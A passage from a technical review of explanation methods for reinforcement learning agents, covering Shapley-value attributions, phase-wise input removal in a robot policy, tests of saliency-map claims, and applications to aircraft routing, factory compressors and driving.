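They illustrate this with a four-state gridworld where going north is always best. The true return is 8 from the two states in the lower row and 9 from the two in the upper row. Without either coordinate, the best prediction is 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces it to 8, so the y-coordinate scores −0.5 in state 1. But the agent goes north whether or not it knows y, and its return from state 1 is 8 either way, so the outcome game gives y a score of zero.

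The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses. A perfect player always draws against a perfect opponent, so its value estimate is always zero and no square gets any credit. When the player has to block a line, the outcome game gives the highest scores to the opponent's two squares on that line.

However, SVERL's outcome scores come from an imagined policy that matches the original as closely as possible using only the known features, so they don't measure the effect of physically covering a sensor. For the vehicle that follows road signs, the correct turn at the second junction leads to a return of 9, while turning at random gives 4. The sign's direction and distance each identify the junction, so SVERL gives each of them 2.5 points. The distance gets these points even if the vehicle never reads it, in which case covering the distance on the real sign would have no effect.

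Beechey and colleagues accept this because the usual alternative, filling in unknown values independently, can create impossible states. But it means a feature can get a high outcome score because it carries useful information, even if the policy doesn't use it.

The scores are also easy to overinterpret. The 2023 paper explained at length why a taxi's x-coordinate mattered less than its y-coordinate in one state. The 2025 paper reports that the two coordinates had been swapped by accident, so the explanation had seemed plausible even though it was for the wrong ranking.

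### Approximating the values

Beechey and colleagues reached the practical limit of exact calculation with a 4 × 4 game of Minesweeper, which has 16 features and about 175,000 states.

Beechey and Şimşek replace the exact calculation for outcomes with three networks:

1. The first predicts the policy's action probabilities from an input with some features masked. It can't tell apart states that look the same after masking, so it learns their average, which is what the behaviour game requires.
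2. The second predicts the return for any combination of explained state and known features. Without it, each combination would be a separate reinforcement learning problem.
3. The third predicts the Shapley values. Training fits the sum of the scores in each random subset to that subset's effect on the return, and a final adjustment makes all the scores add up to the correct total.

They tested the networks on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, small enough to calculate the exact values. All three networks reached a mean squared error below 0.01, but errors in the earlier networks made the later ones less accurate. For behaviour, they could skip the first network by using one randomly chosen matching state instead of the average. This halved the total training and avoided the error passed on from that network.

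The largest version had 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training settled there too, after about as many updates as in the versions with 24 and 30 features. The method can therefore run at that size, but the accuracy of its scores there is untested because no exact values were available for comparison. There is also no proof that the second network converges, and the experiments did not cover continuous states, such as camera images or joint angles.

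### Rerunning a robot with inputs removed in phases

In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) measure both which inputs mattered and when. They studied OpenVLA-OFT, a *vision-language-action* (VLA) model, which is a robot policy that turns images and an instruction into actions and is built on a vision-language model. The model performed 30 simulated robot-arm tasks from LIBERO, ten each from the Spatial, Object and Goal groups.

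For each task, they start with one successful run and divide it into phases at points where the robot's actions change. They scale each part of the action, such as movement along one axis, by its standard deviation. For a possible boundary with $n_L$ steps before it and $n_R$ after, they calculate

$$C = \sqrt{\frac{n_L n_R}{n_L + n_R}}\;\big|\bar a_{\text{before}} - \bar a_{\text{after}}\big|,$$

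where the bars denote average actions. They keep the strongest boundary for each part of the action if C exceeds 5. With 40 steps on each side, the averages would have to differ by at least 1.12 standard deviations. The policy plans eight actions at a time and receives new input only between plans, so they merge nearby boundaries and move each one to the nearest multiple of eight. This gave three to six phases per task.

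The four kinds of input, or *modalities*, are a fixed camera, a camera on the robot's wrist, the arm's own state, and the written instruction. Each combination of a phase and a modality is one player, called a *block*, so a run with five phases has 20 blocks.

Removing a block means replacing that input throughout the phase with an average image, an average arm state, or an empty instruction. The robot then runs again from the same start, and the simulator produces new observations each time the policy needs input. If a missing wrist image has made the arm drift, the fixed camera shows the arm in its new position, and the policy can correct the error.

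A block's score is its Shapley value for task success. Calculating this exactly for 20 blocks would require testing about a million combinations. Kim and Park instead sample 128 random orderings. For each ordering, they run the episode with every block replaced, then restore the blocks one at a time and run it again after each change, for a total of 128 × 21 = 2,688 runs. All runs in an ordering share a random seed, so differences between them are less likely to come from chance.

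The most important modality changed between neighbouring phases in 25 of the 30 tasks. In the Spatial tasks, the wrist camera mattered early and the arm's state later. In the Object tasks, the fixed camera became more important towards the end, while in the Goal tasks the instruction mattered most near the start. Kim and Park allow ties for first place, so a modality can stay in the lead through a change, as at least one did in 55 of the 92 changes they counted.

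Studies that remove the instruction for whole runs only partly support this pattern. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that a blank instruction hardly affected OpenVLA-OFT in the Object tasks. But it reports a significant drop only in a group of longer tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the instruction's prominence in the Goal tasks here. *Let It Be Simple* tested another policy and found that removing the instruction reduced success in the Goal tasks to 8.8%.

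### Do the scores predict what happens?

Kim and Park tested the rankings by replacing the top one to five blocks and measuring the loss of success (deletion), and by keeping only those blocks and measuring how much success returned (insertion). They compared their method with four others:

- *Phase-restricted Shapley values* vary the modalities within one phase and leave the other phases intact.
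- *Leave-one-out* replaces one block at a time and records the loss of success.
- *Immediate action sensitivity* records how much replacing an input changes the next actions, much like per-step saliency.
- The last method ranks the blocks at random.

| Ranking method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| IMPACT-VLA | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Phase-restricted Shapley values | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.780 | 0.017 |
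| Immediate action sensitivity | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

IMPACT-VLA was clearly better than immediate action sensitivity on both tests. This is good evidence for rerunning the episode, although the deletion test favours a method that uses the same replacements and measure of success. Action sensitivity was still far better than random, and its deletion score was about three-quarters of the way from random's to IMPACT-VLA's.

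The evidence for treating all phases as one game is weaker. The results weren't statistically clearly different from those of phase-restricted Shapley values, or from those of leave-one-out on the deletion test. Leave-one-out did much worse on the insertion test, as expected if some blocks are redundant.

### When later inputs compensate for earlier ones

The single game makes it possible to measure interactions between phases. The strongest positive interaction was between early wrist images and later readings of the arm's state. Among the 1,046 pairs with negative interactions, replacing the earlier block raised the later block's average contribution to success from 0.025 to 0.082, a 3.3-fold increase. This ratio is less informative than it looks, because a negative interaction means that the later block contributes more when the earlier one is replaced, so choosing those pairs guarantees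 an increase.

A fairer test measured selected pairs again in new random combinations. The average interaction was −0.066 for 38 pairs selected as redundant, +0.182 for 52 selected as complementary, and close to zero for 60 control pairs. Redundancy was therefore real on average, but some pairs changed sign.

Kim and Park also distinguish two kinds of recovery after the loss of an early input. In *behavioural recovery*, a later input brings the arm back towards its original path. In *functional recovery*, a later input contributes more to success than it would if nothing were missing. Suppose the robot always succeeds with all its inputs, or with only the later one missing. If it succeeds 90% of the time without the earlier input but only 30% without both, the later input raises the success rate by 60 percentage points when the earlier one is missing and not at all otherwise. The table shows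 how often each kind occurred in pairs where losing the early input had pushed the arm off its path.

| Kind of recovery | Complementary pairs | Redundant pairs | Control pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 20.0% | 22.9% | 50.0% |
| Functional | 6.0% | 81.3% | 18.8% |
| Both | 2.0% | 18.8% | 6.3% |

In 62.5% of the redundant pairs, success recovered even though the robot did not return to its original path. The robot can finish the task by another route, so measuring its distance from the original path would overstate the damage. Returning to the path is also poor evidence of compensation, since it was most common in the control pairs.

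Both findings depend on how Kim and Park measure recovery. The functional rate is high partly because they selected those pairs for negative interactions, which measure almost the same thing as recovery. They acknowledge this overlap. They also compare positions at the same moment in each run, so a robot that follows the original path one second late counts as having left it.

### Objections to rerunning episodes

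**Number of runs.** Using 128 orderings for all 30 tasks takes about 78,000 runs, and Kim and Park repeated this for four kinds of replacement. At one minute per run, a typical task would occupy a real robot for about 45 hours, and no one could restore exactly the same starting conditions each time. Methods that need fewer runs are often good enough. Phase-restricted values need at most 16 combinations per phase, and their deletion scores were similar. The full method is worth the extra runs mainly for testing whether one phase compensates for another.

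**Unnatural inputs.** As with any perturbation method, the policy may fail just because the replacement is unfamiliar. Kim and Park repeated the analysis using grey images, blur and noise to replace the camera images. The rankings correlated at 0.73 to 0.82 with one another, and 86% to 93% of the top three blocks matched. But the replacements for the arm's state and the instruction stayed the same, which probably made the rankings agree more. Kim and Park recommend relying on the rankings more than on the size of the scores.

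An agent can also succeed by accident when given a replaced input. *DeRail* (2026) replaced the camera images of five robot policies for whole runs and examined the runs that still succeeded. Those runs didn't look like normal attempts at the task, and their success was largely coincidental. A score based only on success counts them, so it makes sense to watch some of the reruns.

The phase boundaries come from a single successful run and stay fixed in every rerun. If losing an input delays the robot, it may still be reaching for a bowl during the phase in which it lifted the bowl in the original run. A high score for the wrist camera in phase 3 therefore refers to a period of time rather than to the act of lifting. Kim and Park describe the phases as periods of time and limit their conclusions to the chosen runs. Repeating the analysis with other successful runs would show how much the results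 depend on the boundaries.

The results also come from one policy, and other policies may rely on different inputs. *ReViP* (2026) reports that masking the arm's state lowered another VLA model's average success on LIBERO only from 94.2% to 90.5%.

**Sampling noise.** Kim and Park checked their sampling on artificial games with known Shapley values. With 128 orderings, the average error stayed below 0.03 and the rank correlation with the true values stayed above 0.89. An error close to 0.03 would still be large relative to many scores, because the scores in a run add up to at most 1, so 20 blocks average at most 0.05 each.

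In a simple case, the robot fails at first, succeeds once a particular block is restored, and keeps succeeding as the rest are restored. Each ordering then gives all its credit to one block. With 128 orderings and 20 blocks, the average block is credited about six times, and the difference between six and eight could easily be chance. Some of the changes in the leading modality may therefore be noise, and Kim and Park don't report how many would be expected by chance. More orderings would reduce the error, but halving it takes four times as many runs.

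## Testing explanations read from saliency maps

Rerunning an episode without an input, as Kim and Park did, tests whether the input mattered. Explanations based on saliency maps usually also include claims about what the agent has learned. Suppose a map of the steering angle is bright over the parked van, and someone concludes that the vehicle has learned to recognise parked vans and drive around them. That conclusion combines four claims, and each can be false even if the ones before it are true.

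| Claim | How it could be false | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The van is salient | The map depends on the method, or hardly depends on what the network learned | Repeat with other methods; randomise the network's weights, as Huber and colleagues did |
| The vehicle uses the van to steer | The steering changed only because a blurred van looks unfamiliar | Show a realistic scene without the van |
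| The network represents a parked van | It responds to the dark shadow underneath | Change the van but keep the shadow, and the reverse |
| That representation makes the vehicle swing out and return | It swings out on this stretch of road anyway | Move or remove the van and rerun the episode |

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe a case in which the second claim was true and the third was false. Pong agents had learned to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball. They played worse when the opponent was hidden or moved differently. Their saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agents seem to be watching everything that matters.

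The fourth claim is the furthest from what a map measures. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a saliency map explains an action from the current state alone, leaving out plans, goals and past events. In their example, an agent walks right because it picked up a blue key earlier and the blue lock is on the right. If the key is visible in the observation, a map can highlight it but won't show how the agent got it.

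### How often researchers test their explanations

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen searched 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map. They found 46 claims about agents in 11 of the papers. All 46 treated bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

To test one of the three explanations, researchers ran a Seaquest agent several more times and confirmed that it usually died by running out of oxygen. They tested the other two by changing the game. A Ms. Pac-Man agent ignored an extra pellet placed right beside its usual route, which suggested that it had memorised the route. After the researchers inverted the aliens' formation in Space Invaders, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them.

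Three out of 46 claims is a low rate, but the sample is uneven. Seventeen of the claims come from one paper, and two of the 11 papers ran at least one such experiment.

Some of the claims were untestable, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. It isn't clear what observation could show otherwise. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating every claim in a fixed form: a set of concepts X is salient, so the agent has learned a representation R, which results in behaviour B. For the vehicle, X could be the van, R a detector for anything blocking the lane, and B steering to the clear side. If this claim is right, the vehicle will also steer around a van parked on the other side of the lane, so a single rerun could prove it wrong.

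### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Atrey and colleagues distinguish three types of intervention by what they change.

| Type | Pixels | State of the game | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Same | Same | Blurring the image of the van |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Same | Mirroring the whole road scene |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed | Moving the vehicle, which also changes how far the van blocks its way |

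Most saliency methods use distortions. In causality research, a *fat-hand* intervention is one that unintentionally changes other things that matter. The table's definition is a little too broad, because a test of the fourth claim has to change the concept on purpose, and this is sound as long as nothing else relevant changes with it.

The experiments in "Exploratory Not Explanatory" used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games whose state researchers can edit directly, and agents trained with the A2C algorithm. They tested three kinds of saliency map: gradient maps, blur maps, and object maps, which mask one object at a time.

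The first experiment tested the best-known explanation of this kind, that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels through the bricks. The reasoning was that if the agent recognises tunnels, a tunnel should be about equally salient wherever it is. Instead, saliency around the tunnel weakened when the whole brick pattern was shifted left and strengthened when it was shifted right. It also changed when the ball and paddle were shifted left along with the bricks. The original saliency around the tunnel therefore depended on location as well as on the tunnel.

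The second experiment used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player. One possible explanation was that the agent used the score to tell where it was on its route. The researchers altered the display in four ways: resetting the score to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, holding it constant, and making it count down from 3,000. Reward fell by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, while the saliency of the score stayed similar. Changes in reward from the original run correlated only weakly with changes in object saliency, with correlations of 0.041 to 0.274.

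This result supports part of the original explanation. Changing the score changed how well the agent played, so the agent did depend on the display, as the maps suggested. But the maps couldn't show how the agent used the score, since similar maps accompanied very different results.

The correlations are hard to interpret. Atrey and colleagues write that only one was statistically significant, but their appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Those p-values appear to come from treating 1,000 consecutive steps as independent, which overstates the evidence. The researchers also set an agent's saliency to zero and kept its reward at the last value after it died, so early deaths alone could affect the correlation.

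The third experiment tested whether enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player, as they seemed to in videos. Atrey and colleagues measured this over 1,000 frames of normal play, then moved enemies closer or further away and measured again. They report no correlation between distance and saliency in either case.

The results in their appendix are less clear-cut. In normal play, the blur maps gave all five enemies negative correlations between distance and saliency, from −0.19 to −0.32, so closer enemies did tend to be brighter. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, and only one was significant. Judging by the p-values, four of the enemies had only about 110 to 160 measurements in this part, but that would normally be enough to detect a correlation of −0.3. The pattern in the videos was therefore probably real for the blur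 maps, but distance didn't cause it. This is a stronger argument for experiments than finding no correlation would have been, because watching more videos wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

### How far the critique reaches

Saliency depends on how much a concept matters at that moment, as well as on whether the agent has the concept. This undermines the Breakout experiment, which relies on the assumption that an agent with a general concept of a tunnel will give the same saliency after a shift. Suppose the vehicle measures perfectly how far a van blocks the lane, b, and steers by 10b/d degrees, where d is the distance to the van in metres. The derivative with respect to b is 2 when the van is 5 metres away and 0.5 when it is 20 metres away. Saliency is therefore three-quarters lower at 20 metres, although the network represents the van equally well at both distances.

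An agent without the concept could also pass the test. Convolutional networks apply the same pattern detectors across the whole image, so a network that responds only to brick edges might produce similar saliency wherever the gap is. A more direct test would count how often the agent sends the ball through the moved tunnel. Atrey and colleagues measured only saliency in this experiment, so they showed that the map was poor evidence of aiming but didn't rule out that the agent aimed.

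The enemy experiment has a similar gap, because distance is an imperfect measure of danger, and a nearby enemy in a separate passage may be harmless. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) measured danger by time to collision in simulated driving, and recorded a transformer's attention weights instead of its gradients. Within individual drives, attention to other road users had an average correlation of 0.29 with collision risk. Across all steps pooled from the 50 drives, the correlation was 0.09, partly because drives differ in their usual levels of risk and attention, and partly because 19 of them had nearly constant risk. These are still correlations from normal driving, and the Amidar result shows how such a correlation can mislead.

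Atrey and colleagues tested only two games and one training algorithm, which is also a narrow basis for a general conclusion. They call their choice of agent arbitrary and present the method as their main contribution. Blüml and colleagues applied the same idea of editing the game to 17 games and many kinds of agent. Most of their changes made the game easier. In Freeway, for example, they stopped all the cars that the player has to avoid. About 130 people tried 15 of the changes, and their average performance rose on 13. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard algorithms, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

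Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents often choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. But an agent that has never seen a stationary car may fail because the scene is new, so a drop in performance doesn't by itself show which cue the agent was using. They didn't test whether saliency maps could have predicted the failures.

### Editing the network

Researchers can also test what a network represents by removing the supposed representation and seeing which ability the agent loses. *Understanding RL Vision* reports this experiment on an agent that plays CoinRun, a running and jumping game with randomly generated levels. The researchers used attribution from a hidden layer to find features that seemed to detect particular objects, such as buzzsaws. They then edited the weights by hand to make the agent blind to buzzsaws and ran it on 10,000 levels.

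| | Failed because of a buzzsaw | Failed for other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.36% |
| Edited agent | 12.76% | 0.29% |
| Original agent, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.15% |

The edit affected buzzsaws and almost nothing else, which is strong evidence that the feature represents them and that the agent uses it to avoid them. But the edit caused only about 39% as much harm as making buzzsaws invisible, so the network must have other ways of detecting them that an attribution to this feature leaves out.

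The researchers found such clear features only in agents trained on many different levels. When they trained an agent on 100 fixed levels, its features focused on irrelevant background objects, and it seemed to have memorised how long each level took. They suggest that varied training leads to features people can interpret, though they call the idea highly unproven. If the idea is right, a general concept of a tunnel would be hard to find in an agent trained on Breakout, because the wall always starts out the same.

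### Comparing attention profiles between agents

Beylier and colleagues respond to the critique by building tests into their use of saliency maps. They measure saliency by object, compare agents trained under controlled conditions, check whether differences in saliency match differences in behaviour, and repeat the analysis with other saliency methods.

They call the object-level average described earlier an *attention profile*. To calculate it, they start with relevance propagation from the output to the last hidden layer and keep the set S of neurons that together carry at least 90% of the relevance. They then trace each neuron back to the pixels. The score of object o is

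$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\;\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in o} R^{(k)}_p(x),$$

where X is a fixed set of 50 inputs, $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron k, and $R^{(k)}_p$ is the part of that neuron's activity traced to pixel p. If two neurons have relevance 0.6 and 0.4, and the ball accounts for 50% of one and 10% of the other, the ball scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34.

The *attention trajectories* in the paper's title show how an agent's attention profile changes over training, not how saliency changes during an episode. Each point on a curve is the agent's profile at one stage of training, measured on the same inputs, so any change must come from the network's weights. In Breakout, attention moved to the ball and paddle before scores improved noticeably. The chosen inputs can't contain overlapping objects, which may exclude moments such as the ball striking the paddle.

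Profiles are better for comparing agents than for comparing objects. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in a version of Pong, even untrained agents gave it much more attention, so a large object can score highly before the agent has learned anything. Comparing the same object in the same frames across agents avoids much of this problem.

In their Atari study, Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. Separation between the algorithms' profiles ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 across the four games, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The two algorithms that learn Q-values, DQN and QR-DQN, relied heavily on the bricks in Breakout and failed when the bricks changed colour. The researchers suspected that the cause was the *replay buffer*, a store of past experience that these algorithms reuse during training. Enlarging the buffer from 100 or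 1,000 entries to 100,000 or more raised attention to the bricks from about 25% to 60%. Smaller buffers also made DQN agents more robust to the colour change. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents. Still, this is much better evidence than a map alone, because changing the suspected cause changed both the saliency and the behaviour.

The custom Pong study varied the reward for a second ball. In one version the ball earned nothing, and in the other agents gained a point for each hit and lost one for each miss. Across 50 agents per version, they attended more to the ordinary ball when the second earned nothing, and more to the second ball when it had its own reward. The separation between the two groups was 0.97. In 100 trials where an agent could reach only one ball, 20 agents from each version most often went for the ball that had received more attention.

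Agents also gave some attention to the unrewarded ball and sometimes hit it, which Beylier and colleagues interpret as an unintended strategy. A simpler possibility is that the balls were hard to tell apart, so an agent may have had to watch both and may sometimes have confused them. The balls were near-white and yellow, but the agents saw the game in greyscale, where the usual conversion gives the balls brightness levels of 236 and 226 out of 255. Beylier and colleagues swapped the colours as a control, but this would hardly change what the agents saw.

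In the third study, an agent controlled a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. It received images and *proprioception*, the body's sense of its own position and movement. In one task, the agent used a joystick to park a remote-controlled car. Its attention to proprioception rose while it was learning to reach the joystick, and its attention to vision rose once rewards depended on parking.

In the other task, the agent had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a screen, and it relied more on proprioception than on vision. The buttons never moved, so it could have learned where to reach without looking at them. To test this, Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 cm. These agents paid more attention to the buttons than ten agents trained with fixed ones, by 1.31 standard deviations (p = 0.009). Gradient maps showed a difference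 in the same direction, but the statistical test was inconclusive.

This is the weakest of the three studies because the agents with moving buttons barely learned the task. Their average score was −4.5, compared with 76.4 for the agents with fixed buttons, so the difference in attention may partly reflect the difference in skill. Moving the buttons for the agents trained with fixed ones would have been more informative. If those agents had kept reaching for the old positions, the test would have shown directly that they weren't using sight to locate the buttons.

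The overall patterns in the custom Pong study and the reliance on bricks in Breakout held with three other saliency methods. But for those methods, Beylier and colleagues measured effects on the hidden layer as a whole, not on the chosen action. These methods placed over 60% of their saliency on the background in the custom Pong games. Agreement between methods makes it less likely that a finding comes from a quirk of one method, though several could share a bias, such as one toward large objects.

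Attribution methods that pass the same test can still disagree. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compares three of them on networks that plan delivery routes. Disturbing the highest-scoring input changed the decision at rates within 2 percentage points of each other for all three methods, but the methods disagreed about which kind of input mattered most. A general statement about what an agent relies on therefore needs more support than one method's good score on a deletion test.

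### Testing explanations automatically

Language models can now turn the output of saliency methods into fluent explanations, which makes untested claims sound more convincing. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) introduces FAX, a system that checks its own explanations before presenting them. FAX splits a draft explanation into separate claims, edits the state in ways that should change the agent's action if a claim is true, and runs the agent's policy on the edited state. For example, to test the claim that an agent made a pickaxe to get iron, FAX can remove the iron and check whether the action changes. It drops or rewrites the claims that fail.

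The tests of FAX used three agents with different goals in Crafter, a game of survival and exploration. A separate language model read each explanation and predicted what the agent would do in edited states. With FAX, 46% of the predictions were correct, compared with 17% for the same system without the checks. When the model writing the explanations reflected on its draft without running the policy, 18% were correct.

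The gain is large, but more than half of the predictions were still wrong. The evaluation also edits states the same way FAX does, which favours explanations that have already passed tests on such edits. Each test covers only the agent's next action, so an explanation could pass and still be wrong about the agent's behaviour over many steps.

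## Flight, driving and industrial control

Most studies that apply saliency maps to aircraft, vehicles or machinery don't test the explanations they draw from the maps. The conclusions they can support therefore depend on what the maps measure.

### An aircraft and a no-fly zone

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, a conference paper by Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, describes a simulated aircraft that has to fly round a no-fly zone. The airspace is a square grid, 40 nautical miles on each side. The aircraft starts at the top centre, (20, 39), and must reach the bottom centre, (20, 0). The no-fly zone is a circle of radius 5 nautical miles centred at (20, 20), on the straight line between the two points. At each step the agent turns 5 degrees left, keeps its heading, or turns 5 degrees right.

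The agent's network has six inputs: the aircraft's x and y coordinates, its distance to the target, its heading, and the x and y coordinates of the zone's centre. The network estimates a Q-value for each of the three actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. The agent loses 200 points for entering the zone. It earns up to 200 points for reaching the target, minus 10 for each nautical mile off-centre.

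For each step, Mehmeti and colleagues calculated the gradient of the largest Q-value with respect to the inputs,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s_i}\,\max_a Q(s,a),$$

then normalised the results and plotted one bar per input. They divided one sample flight into three phases:

| Steps | Prominent inputs | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0–140 | Zone centre, with distance to target rising | Balancing safety and progress |
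| 150–200 | Zone centre at its peak | Avoiding the zone |
| 200–315 | Distance to target, then x | Lining up with the target |

The flight shows that the agent can get around the zone, but the maps are much weaker evidence of how it does so. The objections below are inferences from the published description, and nobody has tested them on the agent itself.

### What the three phases may mean instead

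The gradient of the largest Q-value explains the expected return, not why the agent turned left instead of flying straight, as in the battery gauge example. The two explanations probably differ a lot here. At a constant speed the aircraft would cover about 0.13 nautical miles per step, so a single 5-degree turn, reversed one step later, would move it sideways by only about 20 metres. The three Q-values should therefore be almost equal at most steps, and a map of the largest would show almost nothing but the state's value, as in Seaquest. The rise of x in the final phase fits this, because the agent loses points for arriving off-centre, so the expected return depends on x whichever way the aircraft turns next.

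The bars for the zone's centre have a more basic problem. The centre is always at (20, 20), so training never shows the network what happens when it moves. Take any trained network and add a term that depends on the centre's x coordinate, $x_c$:

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) + k\,(x_c - 20).$$

The added term is zero in every state the agent visits, so both networks fly identically and fit the training data equally well. But their derivatives with respect to $x_c$ differ by k, which can be any number. The size of the bar therefore depends mostly on the network's random starting weights and the details of training, since the rewards barely constrain it.

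The bar can still change during a flight because a constant input acts like an offset added to each hidden neuron, and the Q-values may be more sensitive to such offsets in some parts of the grid than in others. A peak near the zone could therefore mean only that the Q-values change steeply there. The agent doesn't need the two centre inputs to avoid a zone that never moves, because it can learn which values of its own x and y are dangerous.

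The timing also fits poorly with the label "avoiding the zone". At a constant speed, an aircraft on the shortest route would draw level with the zone's centre at about step 150 and leave the zone's edge soon afterwards, so most of the avoiding would be over before the peak. The choice of which side to pass on falls in the phase that Mehmeti and colleagues describe as balanced.

The target's prominence in the final phase is also ambiguous, because the distance to the target, δ, follows from x and y. Directly above the target, δ equals y. If a network's Q-value falls by 2 per nautical mile there, the fall could come entirely from δ, entirely from y, or half from each, so networks that behave identically could produce different bars.

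### A gradient and a rerun that would answer the question

To explain a turn, we can use the difference D between the Q-value of the chosen action and that of an alternative, such as flying straight. We should also let the distance change when the position changes:

$$\frac{dD}{dx} = \frac{\partial D}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial D}{\partial \delta}\cdot\frac{x - 20}{\delta}.$$

The same calculation for y, plus the plain derivative for heading, would show what favoured the turn. The bars for the zone's centre would still be unreliable, because the arbitrary term k could differ between actions. Fixing them requires training the agent with the zone in many different places.

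The retrained agent could then fly twice from the same start, once with the zone at (20, 20) and once with it 3 nautical miles further left. If the agent uses the zone's coordinates to plan its route, the route should shift to suit the new position. This test would be less informative on the original agent. If its route stayed the same, it would be ignoring the coordinates, but a changed route might only mean that the new numbers were unfamiliar.

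The starting heading varies at random over 90 degrees. If the middle of that range points straight at the target, about two-thirds of the headings would miss the zone even if the aircraft never turned. A fair set of reruns should start with the aircraft heading for the zone.

### Compressed air in a factory

In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to run the compressors that supply air to a tool factory. The full system has one fixed-speed and two variable-speed compressors. The agent receives the air pressure, a forecast of demand for the next 5 to 25 seconds, and the current level of each compressor, and sets their output. In a simulation based on factory measurements, it used about 4% less energy than the installed controller on one representative day, mainly by keeping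 the pressure lower.

Bezold and colleagues generated 800 random states and averaged the absolute gradient of the policy's output with respect to each input. The policy's output is a suitable target for asking what drives the agent's decisions. Pressure ranked first in all four versions of the system they tested, which had between one and three compressors. The first forecast value came next, and the compressor levels scored low.

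They warn that the scores don't translate into physical units, and recommend using them to rank the inputs. But the ranking also depends on how each input is scaled. Their normalised pressure runs from about −0.3 to 0.3, while the forecast runs up to about 1, so pressure needs a gradient about 1.7 times as large as the forecast's to have the same effect over its full range.

They also calculated Shapley values, which don't change when an input is rescaled. Pressure still ranked first, so its rank isn't due only to the choice of units. Its lead over the other inputs was smaller, as one would expect if its narrow range had inflated the gradient. In the version with three compressors and three forecast values, the two methods produced different second-place inputs, with the Shapley values ranking one compressor's level above the first forecast.

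Both rankings describe random states rather than the states the factory is usually in. A good controller keeps the pressure within a narrow band, so on a normal day most changes in its output might come from the forecast. The gradients also leave out the network's LSTM memory.

In the most informative test, which was also simpler, Bezold and colleagues fixed the pressure and raised the demand forecast from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity. The output rose smoothly with one compressor, but with three it jumped at certain levels of demand, as if the agent were bringing in another machine. Averaging gradients over random states would reveal little about these jumps, since few of the states fall exactly where one occurs.

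They also examined an agent after only five rounds of training and found that a compressor level ranked first. They conclude that attributions are meaningful only for a well-trained agent. However, the ranking may have correctly described a bad policy, which would help in finding out what is wrong with it.

Another analysis plots Shapley values over time while demand or pressure follows a set pattern. It holds the other inputs fixed, so the pressure doesn't respond to the compressors as it would in a closed loop. One could rerun the representative day with the forecast replaced by its average to test how much of the 4% energy saving comes from anticipating demand.

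### Maps fast enough for driving

Explanations have to be computed faster for a vehicle than for a compressor. *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* (Xing, Nagata and colleagues, 2022) trained a policy to drive on a motorway in the simulator CARLA, using a camera image every 0.05 seconds. A blur map took 0.97 seconds to compute, and 19 more images arrived in that time. A plain gradient map took 0.0021 seconds, but it was noisy and looked much the same in every frame.

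Their solution is to train a second policy, the student, whose gradient maps are cleaner. The student learns to copy the original policy, the teacher, while a penalty reduces its gradients wherever the teacher's blur map is dark:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\; M_i^{\text{blur}} \le 0.1} M_i^{\text{grad}} \;+\; \alpha\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{student}}\big).$$

Here N is the number of pixels, $M^{\text{blur}}$ is the teacher's blur map and $M^{\text{grad}}$ is the student's gradient map, both scaled to a maximum of 1. The blur maps, which are slow to compute, are needed only during training, for 2,500 images in the driving task. After training, the student's gradient maps highlighted nearby vehicles and the kerb, much as the blur maps did.

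This resemblance isn't independent evidence that the maps are right, because the training rewards it. The map is still a true derivative, but it describes the student, so it explains the driving only if the student is the policy that drives. Mistakes in the teacher's blur maps would also make the training suppress the wrong gradients.

The choice of target creates a blind spot. Xing and colleagues weight the gradient of each action's probability by the probability itself, which amounts to differentiating a measure of how concentrated the policy is:

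$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\frac{\partial \pi(a|s)}{\partial s_i} = \frac{\partial}{\partial s_i}\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \pi(a|s)^2\Big).$$

Suppose a vehicle steers left or right with probability 0.45 each and goes straight with probability 0.1. A patch that raises the probability of left by 0.01 and lowers that of right by 0.01 scores 0.0045 − 0.0045 = 0. The map would be dark over that patch even though it affects which way the vehicle steers, and the penalty wouldn't discourage the student from relying on background details for that choice.

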